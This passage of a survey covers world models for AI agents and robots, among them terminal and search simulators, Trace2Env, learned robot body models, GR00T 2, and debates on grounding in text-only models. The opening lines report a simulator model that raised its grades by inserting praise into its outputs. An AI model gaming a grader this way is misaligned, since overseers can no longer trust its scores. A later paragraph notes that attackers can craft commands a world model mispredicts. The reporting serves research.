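In the third stage, the model learned to raise its grades by inserting praise into the predicted output, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded and every field was filled in correctly. Zuo and colleagues countered this with the checking programs and stricter rules for the grader.

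The prompt for simulating a terminal begins with a task description, which tells the model to predict exactly what a Linux terminal would display. The action space then defines the possible inputs as keystrokes and waiting times. The initial state comes next and, in one example, describes an Ubuntu machine with listed software versions, 16 GB of memory and 41 GB of free disk space. Demonstrations follow, with sample commands and their output. An optional simulation instruction sets special conditions. In the example, it overrides the initial state with only 2 GB of free space and specifies that a large package should download completely and then fail to unpack. Later commands should show a full disk and the partial download.

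To measure accuracy, Zuo and colleagues collected 2,170 replies from real environments. A language model graded each prediction against the real reply for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The text of a file had to match exactly, but a process number only had to be plausible. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.71 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25, though these grades are not percentages of correct predictions. A lead of half a point is weak support for the abstract's claim that the model "significantly outperforms existing frontier models", and on terminal tasks it scored 57.73, below Claude Opus 4.8's 59.18. Long and colleagues later tested a general DeepSeek model on the terminal tasks with the benchmark's ordinary prompt, and it scored 60.65.

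The effect of the training itself is clearer. It raised the smaller model's average from 47.73 to 56.39, and the larger model's from 54.74. Search results were the hardest to predict because they depend on what is on the web at that moment. The best score on them was 37.82.

Zuo and colleagues also measured how often an agent's predictions were correct. They trained a smaller Qwen model to predict environments' replies, then gave it Terminal-Bench tasks. The explicit predictions in its reasoning matched the real replies 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. Its success rate on the tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The model may have made predictions at different moments before and after the training, so the accuracy figures aren't a perfectly controlled comparison.

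One task shows how a better prediction can help. A mail server rejected a mailing-list address as unknown. Before training, the agent predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the address, and kept changing the routes until time ran out. After training, the agent predicted that the server would check the address first, and added the address to the list of known recipients.

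Qwen-AgentWorld can also stand in for the environment while another agent trains. Zuo and colleagues trained one copy of a search agent with a live search engine and another with simulated results. They tested both on WideSearch, which requires collecting facts from the real web into tables. The agent scored 34.0% before training, 50.3% after training in simulation, and 45.6% after training with the live engine.

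The simulation's facts were deliberately invented, so accuracy doesn't explain its advantage. One scenario, for example, is set in a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. The invented facts kept the agent from answering from memory. Zuo and colleagues also had the simulator withhold full answers from its search snippets, so the agent had to open the pages. It went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4.0, while the copy trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. A live search engine with shortened snippets might have taught the same habit.

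Simulation without special instructions did not help agents that use software tools, whose score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The score rose to 36.1% when the simulator was given a description of the hidden state and instructions to introduce faults, such as intermittent errors. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a simulator needs a detailed initial state, and that training becomes less effective without one.

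### State in text, state in code

Qwen-AgentWorld has no file system, so after it predicts the result of a deletion, the only record is the text, which it has to interpret correctly in every later prediction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* contrasts free text with two stricter representations: structured records, which list objects and their properties in a fixed format, and executable code, which computes what happens to those objects.

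A language model could simulate a file system by writing a small program that keeps a table of file names and contents. Deleting a file removes its row, and reading a file looks up its row, so the file will still be gone 200 commands later. But the program can be accurate only about the behavior the model included. Without a second table of open files, it would wrongly report 30 GB of free space every time it simulated the deletion in the terminal session. Code is also impractical for simulating a search engine, or a company system whose rules nobody outside has seen.

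Trace2Env, the system by Long and colleagues, combines a language model with stored state and rules. It first compiles a "worldbook" from recorded interactions, which contains the possible actions, the kinds of state to track, examples of real replies, and rules inferred from them. During a simulation, it handles each action as follows:

1. The language model consults the worldbook, the current state and the history of the session.
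2. It proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state.
3. A separate program applies the changes to a copy of the state and checks them against the rules.
4. If they pass, the program saves the changes and returns the reply. Otherwise it rejects the proposal.

Trace2Env treats anything missing from the stored state as unknown rather than nonexistent. It also separates facts about one session from general knowledge. A recording may show how a terminal displays a file, but the same file may not exist on the next machine.

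With GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, Trace2Env raised the average grade for predicting single replies in seven environments from 69.5 with an ordinary prompt to 75.9. Adding the worldbook to an ordinary prompt gave 74.4, while the stored state and checks without the worldbook gave 70.8. Most of the improvement on single replies therefore came from the worldbook's information about how the environment had behaved before. Stored state should matter more in a long session, where each predicted reply becomes part of the history for the next.

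### Long rollouts

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that trained models predict the next state with about 99% accuracy in ALFWorld and SciWorld, two text games about household tasks and science experiments. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would make 50 correct predictions in a row only about 61% of the time.

Long and colleagues tested long rollouts in the same two games. An agent played each task in the real game and then in a simulation of it. They then repeated the simulation's moves in the real game to see whether the moves still worked.

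| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when repeating the simulated moves in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ordinary prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, ordinary prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

When the simulator had an ordinary prompt, the agent did better in the simulation than in the real game, but almost none of its ALFWorld solutions worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had the same problem when it mastered a dream in which the monsters never fired. In one ALFWorld task, the agent tried to "put" a tissue box somewhere, but the game doesn't accept that command. The simulator with the ordinary prompt predicted that the box was now in place, and its later predictions were consistent with that error. Trace2Env predicted that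 nothing would happen. The agent then found the box still in its inventory, read the help text and used the correct command, "move".

Besides stored state and rule checks, Trace2Env had a worldbook compiled from 40 successful games, which the ordinary prompt lacked. Knowing the right command may account for much of the gap between 3% and 85%, so the gap doesn't show how much the stored state and rule checks contributed. Text games are also far simpler than a server with other users. Even so, the 97% is a reason not to judge a simulator by how well agents do inside it.

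Sun and colleagues question whether predicting output is worthwhile when the agent can run the real command and read the real reply. They are clearly right about commands that list a folder. Prediction is most useful for commands that the agent can't undo, but a wrong prediction also does the most damage there. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) showed in *False Prophets* that an attacker can craft commands or scripts whose effects the world model will predict wrongly.

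## How a model represents the agent's own body

A body model represents the agent's shape, sensors and actuators (the parts that move it, such as motors), and how those actuators respond to commands. A wrong prediction can also come from an error in this model. For example, a robot may knock over a mug because its model makes the forearm two centimetres too short.

### Forward and inverse models

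A forward model predicts the sensory result of a motor command. An inverse model finds a command that will produce a wanted result.

Suppose a robot arm moves flat above a kitchen counter. It has a shoulder and an elbow, 30 cm apart, and another 30 cm from the elbow to the hand. If the shoulder angle is θ₁ and the elbow angle is θ₂, both counted leftwards from straight, then the hand's position relative to the shoulder, in centimetres, is

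forward = 30 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
left = 30 sin θ₁ + 30 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand is 30 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left. From there, small turns of δθ₁ at the shoulder and δθ₂ at the elbow (in radians) move it forward by about −30δθ₁ − 30δθ₂ cm and left by about 30δθ₁ cm. The coefficients −30, −30, 30 and 0 form a Jacobian matrix, which relates small changes in the command to small changes in position.

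To move the hand 3 cm to the left, the inverse model has to run this calculation backwards. Turning the shoulder 0.1 radians (5.7°) to the left moves the hand 3 cm left but also 3 cm back, so the elbow has to turn 5.7° to the right to cancel the backward movement.

Inverse models are harder to learn than forward models because different commands can have the same result. For example, an arm with two 30 cm segments puts the hand in the same place with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90° as it does with the shoulder at 90° and the elbow at −90°. A network that learns from both solutions and outputs their average, 45° and 0°, will hold the arm out straight and miss the target by almost 18 cm. One remedy is to learn only the forward model, which has a single right answer for each command, and use it to search for a command that works.

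A forward model also helps a robot separate the effects of its own movements from outside changes. When the hand moves 3 cm to the left, a mug on the counter should shift 3 cm to the right in the wrist camera's view. The robot subtracts this predicted shift from the observed one. If the difference is zero, the mug has stayed where it was. If the mug shifted by 5 cm, something else must have caused the other 2 cm, such as a person pushing it. Human vision seems to work in a similar way. The room looks still when the eyes move, but appears to jump if someone presses gently on the side of one eye. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the eyes' movement from a copy of its commands to the eye muscles, and there is no such command when a finger moves the eye.

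The leftover shift may also come from an error in the body model. If the elbow is worn and stops two degrees short of every command, the hand ends up about 1 cm too close to the robot, and the mug seems to have moved 1 cm away. The robot can't tell from one observation whether the mug moved or the elbow stopped short, but it can tell from more movements. The elbow's error returns whenever the elbow turns, and no new error appears while the arm is still. Shifts caused by a person moving the mug would not follow this pattern.

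### Robots that learn their own structure

Engineers usually write the forward model by hand from the robot's design, which works until the robot breaks or somebody changes it. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot that inferred its own structure from a few movements. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its software started with the number of limbs but not their arrangement, and repeated three steps:

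1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The software built 15 candidate body models, each a small physics simulation, to explain all the recordings so far.
3. It searched for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

After 16 rounds, the software used the best candidate to plan a way of walking, without further practice on the real robot. In 30 runs of each method, this process found the right arrangement of limbs more often than random movements did, with the same number of movements and similar computation. When the robot lost the lower part of a leg, the process identified the shorter leg and produced a new way of walking.

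The more the candidate models disagreed, the more wrong they tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.43. This is useful because a robot can measure how much its models disagree but not, directly, how wrong they are. After the damage, the software varied only the sizes of the limbs and kept their arrangement fixed, so it could not have discovered an extra limb. The real robot's walk also differed somewhat from the simulated one, probably because friction is hard to predict.

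A model of the body as a set of jointed rods is enough for planning a walk, but reaching past a cupboard door requires a model of the whole arm's shape. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to represent this shape. The network takes the arm's joint angles and a point in space, and outputs the distance from the point to the arm's surface. A planner can use these distances to check whether any part of the arm would touch an obstacle at given joint angles.

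Chen and colleagues trained the model on 7,888 scans from five depth cameras around an arm that moved at random. Each scan took about eight seconds, for a total of roughly 17 hours. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, they then had the arm reach for a target without hitting a block. In 100 trials, the planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of these worked. The three failures are a reason to add a safety margin before using such a model near people.

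To test recovery from damage, Chen and colleagues unplugged one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and in another test attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The software first noticed that its predicted shape no longer matched a new scan. It then searched for the joint angles that would best explain the scan, and compared them with the commands. If one joint always appears to be at 90°, whatever the command, its motor has failed. If every joint matches its command but the shape is still wrong, the body itself has changed. About 50 new scans and eight minutes of training corrected the model. The diagnosis covered only these two faults, however, and assumed that they never occur together. (*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) later obtained models of two arms from camera video of random movements.)

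### Neural Jacobian Fields

A soft rubber hand has no joint angles to measure, because it bends everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, avoid the problem by learning how each point on the robot moves. From one picture I, their network estimates a Jacobian matrix J for every point x, so that

δx = J(x, I) δu

where δu is a small change in the commands to the actuators and δx is the resulting movement of the point. They call the collection of all these matrices a Neural Jacobian Field.

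For the hand of the two-joint arm, J would contain the four coefficients calculated above. For a point on the upper arm, the elbow command's coefficients would be zero, because bending the elbow doesn't move the upper arm. The field therefore records which motor drives which part, although nobody labels the parts.

Li and colleagues trained the network on two to three hours of video from 12 depth cameras, which recorded a robot carrying out random commands. In each training step, the network received one camera's picture and a command, and predicted how points on the robot would move in three dimensions. The system converted this prediction into the movement that a second camera should record, and training reduced the difference between that and the movement the camera had actually recorded. After training, one camera is enough to control the robot. About 12 times a second, the system searches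 for the command whose predicted movement is closest to the desired movement.

It has to recalculate this often because a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes. For the two-joint arm, turning both joints by 0.1 radians puts the hand within 2 mm of the predicted position. If the turns were ten times as large, the prediction would be off by more than 14 cm.

| Robot | Average error in predicted movement | Error after a controlled movement |
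|---|---|---|
| Allegro, a rigid hand with 16 joints | 1.3 pixels | under 3° per joint and 4 mm per fingertip |
| Soft wrist-like platform | 3.6 pixels | 7.3 mm, with weights attached |
| Poppy, a $270 arm with loose joints | 6.8 pixels | under 6 mm |

The Poppy arm had the worst predictions but still came within 6 mm of its targets, because the camera revealed each error and the next command corrected it. Good control is therefore weak evidence of an accurate body model, as it was with the pole-balancing agents.

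Li and colleagues also glued a rod carrying 350 g of weights to the soft platform, which made it tilt even at rest, and the system still reached its target without retraining. In another test, they controlled a $300 soft hand on an ordinary robot arm, which picked a tool out of a glass and pushed an apple with the tool. MIT's *Robot, know thyself* notes that the soft hand contains no sensors and describes the method as giving robots "a kind of bodily self-awareness". The network learns only how commands relate to visible movement, which is narrower than that phrase suggests.

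A camera may not show whether a robot's foot is touching the ground, and that contact changes what moving the leg will do. Handling objects well also requires sensing contact. Li and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors. The cameras took each training picture after the robot had settled, so the field predicts where a point will come to rest but not how it gets there, which matters for a fast swing. Each new robot also needs its own recordings.

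### One model for many robots

Some of what a robot has to learn is the same for every robot. For example, a mug falls when any gripper releases it. But the same motor command can move different robots differently. If a second two-joint arm has a 40 cm upper arm and a 20 cm forearm, the command that moved the first arm's hand 3 cm to the left would move the second arm's hand 4 cm.

Engineers can give the network an embodiment label, an extra input that identifies the robot, so that it learns a different response for each robot. A new robot's label is useless until the network has trained on data from that robot.

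Designers can also choose a shared action space, in which the model outputs actions that apply to every robot, such as "move the gripper 3 cm left". Each robot's own inverse model then converts the action into joint commands, which are 5.7° at each joint for the first arm and 4.3° for the second. This is convenient for grippers, but no gripper movement corresponds to bending one finger of a hand. Alternatively, the model can learn its own codes for actions, as Genie learned codes for the changes between video frames, and a small network for each robot can translate these codes into motor commands.

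A world model usually needs the robot's current joint positions as input. An arm can hold its hand in the same place with its elbow bent either way, and moving the hand 3 cm to the left might take a turn of the elbow alone in one position but a different combination of joint turns in the other. A wrist camera might not show which way the elbow is bent, but the joint readings do. Robots differ in how many joints they have, so the model often needs a robot-specific network to process these readings.

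*GR00T N1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that controls single-arm, two-arm and humanoid robots with one set of weights. NVIDIA trained a later version, GR00T N1.6, on data from several robots, including two-armed YAM robots and the Unitree G1 humanoid. Before testing it on real robots, NVIDIA trained it further on a small dataset for each task, so sharing the weights reduced but didn't eliminate the work for each robot.

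### Predicting video and actions together

Many robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements and need not predict how the scene will change. A world action model predicts both the movements and the scene. According to Wang and colleagues, an early system called UniPi did this in sequence, first generating a video of the task and then inferring the actions that would produce it. If o is what the robot observes, v the future video and a the actions, UniPi's approach corresponds to

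p(v, a | o) = p(v | o) · p(a | v, o)

The first factor generates video and involves no motor commands, so it can be trained on footage of people. The second is an inverse model, which infers actions from the video, and training it requires recordings of robots. When the two run in sequence, the video may show a movement the robot can't make. A joint model generates video and actions in a single process, so each can influence the other.

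NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in Texas in November 2026. The model takes the robot's current state, recent camera frames and an instruction, and generates future frames together with movements, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). Small modules for each type of robot convert the result into motor commands. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents the model as part of NVIDIA's work on delicate tasks such as connecting cables. NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on Cosmos, its platform of world models. NVIDIA (2026) described the latest version, Cosmos 3, as the first to combine world generation, visual reasoning and action simulation. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* reports that Cosmos 3 can output joint angles and gripper positions.

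About 92% of the roughly 436,000 hours of recordings used to train GR00T 2 show people at work, filmed with head-mounted cameras. The rest come from handheld grippers and remotely controlled robots. To find out whether the human video helped, NVIDIA varied the amount of it and tested the model on 72 tasks with a real robot called Dexter. The score rose from 50% with no human video to 70% with all of it.

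This supports training on human video, but not necessarily predicting future frames. NVIDIA had already reported that increasing human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion for GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model. That video came with hand tracking, which gives some information about actions. Joint prediction may matter most for the much larger supply of video without hand tracking. Showing that would require comparing two models trained on the same video, only one of which predicts future frames.

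NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) gives average success rates of 40% with no demonstration on that robot, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. Segye Ilbo's *엔비디아, 로봇 정밀 손작업 가르치는 AI 공개…시연 5회에 성공률 95%* attributes the last two figures to NVIDIA. Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data. But NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% is weak evidence of how well it would do on an arbitrary new task. Even among the chosen tasks, there were 10 that the model never completed without a demonstration.

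In other tests, the model learned a task from demonstrations by a different body. Dexter, a robot with two mechanical hands, lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of attempts after the model learned from human demonstrations. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after demonstrations with a handheld gripper. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports both results and adds that the model still needs some general movement data from the target robot to adapt to its build. In these tests, the model already had such data, but none of the robot doing the task.

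Engineers would have to leave every recording of one robot out of the training data to test transfer to an unseen body. Google DeepMind (2026) claims that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to new robot bodies with a few hours of data, but that still requires data from the new body. Altered robots offer a milder test. Measurements showed success for the soft platform with weights on top, helped by the camera feedback, but failure for the arm with the plastic stick, because the model kept predicting the old shape until it had trained on new scans. Wang and colleagues still count transfer between bodies among the field's open challenges.

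GR00T 2 has no sense of touch, and it sometimes misses small errors such as a half-turned screw. According to Infobae, a humanoid succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a spill with a towel under its foot. That task depends on the pressure under the foot, which a camera doesn't show.

GR00T 2 did better on long tasks when paired with a reasoning model that divides a job into steps and checks progress. Together, the two models assembled three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. But the reasoning model also slowed the robot, which waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions in a waste-sorting task. General models that control robots directly can be slower still. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robotics benchmark called RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds per inference, while a small version of GR00T 2 takes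 about an eighth of a second to predict its next movements. A robot that waits 18 seconds for a prediction can't react in time to something like a mug tipping over.

### Whether tools and permissions count as a body

A software agent that repairs a web service has no arm, but it acts through a command line and an account with certain permissions. A model of these tools and permissions serves the same purpose in planning as a model of a body, by helping the agent rule out actions it can't carry out. A plan to edit a file the account has no permission to change will fail, just as a robot with a 60 cm arm will fail to reach a mug 70 cm away.

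A forward model is useful here too. If the agent sends the service 20 test requests and then finds 50 new ones in the log, it can attribute 20 to itself and 30 to customers. As with the worn elbow, an error may come from the surroundings or from the agent itself. Some websites reply "not found" both when a page doesn't exist and when the account isn't allowed to see it. Requesting another page that certainly exists in the same restricted area would help the agent tell which is the case.

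The comparison has limits. An arm's Jacobian changes gradually, so observing a movement in one position helps predict movements in nearby positions, whereas being able to read one file may not help an agent predict whether it can read the next. Learning by trying random commands would also be reckless on a live server. The agent can often request a list of its permissions from the system, though a robot has no equivalent way to find the length of its forearm.

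The boundary between the agent and its surroundings is also less clear. The agent's tools may run on the server it is repairing, so a full disk can disable both the service and the agent's text editor. If another program is using the same account, that program's commands will appear in the log as the agent's.

The most important difference is that permissions determine what the agent can do but also record somebody's decision about what it may do, and these can differ. If the agent finds an administrator's password in a file, it can immediately do more, but nobody has authorised it to use the password. A body model represents only what the agent can do, so the agent needs a separate representation of what its users have allowed.

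## What sensory and motor experience adds to learning from text

A robot can find out how heavy a mug is by lifting it. A language model trained only on text depends on what people have written about mugs, and people rarely mention the weight. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model's word "mug" refers to mugs. The word could refer to them even if the model is wrong about most facts about them, so how much the model can learn about mugs is a separate question, which experiments can help to answer.

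### The dictionary and the octopus

Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal representation and the thing in the world it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his thought experiment, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word keeps leading to more Chinese words. A human reader could give the symbols meaning from outside, but Harnad wanted to know how a machine's symbols could have meaning without an interpreter. He proposed connecting them to the senses through representations that preserve an object's shape as the senses receive it, and others that pick out the features distinguishing, say, mugs from bowls.

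In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to question whether language models can learn meaning from text alone. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegrams through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when the castaway asked about building a coconut catapult, because it had never come across a coconut.

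Language models often give plausible answers to that kind of question, though they are trained on far more text than two people's telegrams. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore drop the prediction that the castaways would notice the change, and suppose that they might never notice. This leaves the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing in themselves, however good they are, which no test of its replies could confirm or refute.

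Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out a related argument about thought:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers denies that genuine thought requires sensory capacities. He adds that language models may have them anyway, if receiving text counts as a sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière write about meaning rather than thought. They accept that a representation needs a connection to the world to mean something, but argue that a model trained only on text can have one.

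### How a text-only model's words could refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière complain that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections:

- **Referential:** the word "mug" is connected to actual mugs.
- **Sensorimotor:** the word is connected to the system's own images of mugs, or to its movements for grasping them.
- **Relational:** the word is connected to other words, such as "cup" and "handle".
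- **Communicative:** two speakers work out that they mean the same thing by the word.
- **Epistemic:** the word is connected to entries in a store of facts.

Only referential grounding connects the word "mug" to the mug itself. The other four kinds of grounding, including Harnad's solution, connect representations to other representations. If a model links the word to a picture of a mug, we still have to explain why the picture is about mugs.

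Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that recordings of sensory and motor experience contain much more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree. In their thought experiment, a brain implant called the sensorigraph records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and engineers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would closely tie the word "mug" to how mugs look and feel and to the motor commands for lifting one. But it has never touched a mug and has only recordings of people's lives, just as a language model has only their writing. They argue that anyone who rejects the language model for lacking direct contact with the world should reject this network too.

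Philosophical theories of representation usually require a causal link that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of learning or selection that gave the representation its function. They don't usually require direct contact with the thing represented. The history matters because a representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke has no function of indicating fire, but if a brain cell evolved to detect edges, its firing when no edge is there is an error.

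Text gives a model's words an indirect causal link to objects. People saw mugs and wrote about them, and the model learned from the writing. Most people have never seen uranium and rely on a similar chain, but when they use the word "uranium", it still refers to uranium.

The training history is harder to find, because learning to predict the next token gives a model the function of matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and further training favours the kinds of answers they prefer. A model that makes a false statement then fails at something it was trained to do. More tentatively, they suggest that worked examples in a prompt could have the same effect, as could training on a game such as Othello, whose rules define a small world.

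The appeal to human feedback is the weakest step in the argument. People reward answers they believe are true, so a convincing falsehood gets as much reward as a fact, and the function that feedback gives a representation may be to win approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly reply that a representation can have the function of tracking something and still get it wrong most of the time. For example, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed predator. But this reply works only if answers are rewarded partly because they are true. That is probably the case for simple facts that raters know or can check, but less so for facts about a server that no rater has seen.

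### Whether thought needs senses

Chalmers's argument relies on the possibility of what he calls a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never had senses or even mental imagery. A classic example that comes close is the "floating man" described by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence in empty air with his sight covered and his limbs apart, and still affirms that he exists. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, so he infers that it is possible unless someone can show what rules it out.

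He considers several theories that thought depends on sensory representations, the environment, tools, the body or movement. In each case, he accepts that some thought does but denies that all of it does. The concept "red" may well consist partly of something visual, but the case that "two" does is much weaker.

An opponent can object that the imagined system may be conceivable but not possible. Thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses, in which case the system would only be doing something that resembles thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that a system that schminks would be on a par with one that thinks. Neither side has decisive evidence. Even if Chalmers is right, it doesn't follow that any language model thinks, and he says he has rebutted only one argument against that claim.

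His view also implies that a being without senses could not fully possess concepts such as "red", "loud" or "painful", concepts of bodily action such as dancing, or perhaps even ordinary spatial concepts. Language would still help it a great deal. For example, reading about Barack Obama would be enough to let it think about him. But it would be like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has learned all the physics of colour in a black-and-white room and has never seen red. It could know how colours are related to one another without knowing what any of them looks like.

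### Colours and the convergence of text and vision models

Text does seem to contain information about how colours relate to one another. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models arrange colour words in a way that corresponds to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look to people. When Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, it produced good codes for other names. One plausible reason is that people use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences more often than "red" and "green".

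The match extends beyond colour. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. A linear mapping could translate between the two kinds of representation, and larger models matched better. Merullo and colleagues (2023) used a linear mapping to feed a vision model's output into a language model, which could then often caption images accurately.

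Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) generalized observations of this kind into the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality that produced their data. A photograph and a description of a kitchen both depend on the kitchen, so a model that gets good enough at predicting either should end up representing the kitchen.

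One way to measure convergence between a vision model and a language model is to compare neighbours. For each of a thousand captioned photographs, a researcher finds the ten other photographs that the vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten other captions that the language model represents as most similar to its caption. The researcher then counts how many of those ten captions belong to those ten photographs. If the average is three out of ten, the score is 0.3.

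Such a score can miss details that a robot needs. Two models can both represent kitchens as more like other kitchens than like beaches, but differ on which way a mug's handle points. A score based on paired captions also measures only the information that a picture and its description share, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text don't carry all the same information. The score should be compared with what unrelated models would get by chance.

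Even a perfect match in structure would not settle what a model's representations refer to. If a model places three words in a row, equally far apart, they could be "red", "orange" and "yellow" or "hot", "warm" and "cool". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that philosophers have known since the 1920s that structure-preserving mappings are too easy to find to determine, by themselves, what a representation is about. On their account, structure helps only when combined with the causal link and the history of learning.

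Still, structure may be most of what matters for predicting performance. Chalmers notes that a text-only version of GPT-4 and a version that also took images got equal or very similar results on standard exams. He argues that this is to be expected, because a powerful enough model should do about as well with text as with images if the text contains all the same information. He may be right, but that condition is hard to meet, since nobody writes out everything in a photograph of a kitchen, let alone the forces on the fingers that lift a mug.

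### What people's ratings of words reveal

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tried to measure what gets lost. They used about 4,442 English words that large groups of people had already rated, 829 in one collection and 3,500 in the other. The ratings covered 18 dimensions:

- seven that don't ask directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is
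- six sensory ones, for example how much people experience a flower by smelling it
- five motor ones, for example how much they experience it through actions of the torso

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated every word four times, using instructions that matched those given to people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether four models agreed with people at least about as well as one person agreed with another. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of 20 motor ones. GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and motor successes.

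A second analysis compared words across several ratings at once. People might give "pasta" and "roses" similar ratings for smell, but pasta is much closer to noodles once taste and appearance count as well. Xu and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of words and checked whether the models' distances matched people's. They report that the similarity between models and people is highest for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, lower for the sensory ones and minimal for the motor ones. The two OpenAI models mostly fit this pattern, with a tiny drop for sensory ratings (0.13 standard deviations) and a large one for motor ratings (1.87). For the two Google models, similarity dropped at the sensory ratings, and the motor ratings were not significantly different from those. The results are good evidence of a gap between sensorimotor and other ratings, but they are mixed on whether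 movement is harder to learn from text than sensation.

The figures for individual dimensions below come from an earlier preprint of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which covered only the OpenAI models. They are rank correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 means the model ranked the words in the same order as people and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

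| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 improved most on the dimensions that people's ratings relate most closely to vision. Across all 18 dimensions, the correlation between improvement and relation to vision was 0.77. In the preprint, this pattern weakened or vanished when a less visual dimension replaced vision in the analysis, as one would expect if images made the difference. However, GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not published, and its ratings for feet and legs improved too, although it had no motor experience. In the published study, models with visual training also match people better on dimensions related to vision, but the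 study still compares finished products, so it can't rule out other causes.

It is also unclear what a bad rating proves. The sample instructions for excitement have the model judge how exciting "human beings think each word is", which it could do from knowledge of human opinion, without any experience of its own.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that a model can learn to rate words much more like people do without any new sensory data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 English words and evaluated it on another 1,572. The match between its sensorimotor profiles and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version fine-tuned only on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 in English. Although the Dutch ratings covered the senses but not movement, training on them still raised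 the match for motor profiles from 0.105 to 0.345.

The training ratings contained no information about how people experience the words in the evaluation set, so the model must have already learned much of this but been bad at expressing it as a rating. That weakens the argument that low scores show missing knowledge. However, a version trained on similar material in a question-and-answer format improved very little, and on average its ratings of individual words were no closer to people's than before. What the model learned from the training was closely tied to the form of the task.

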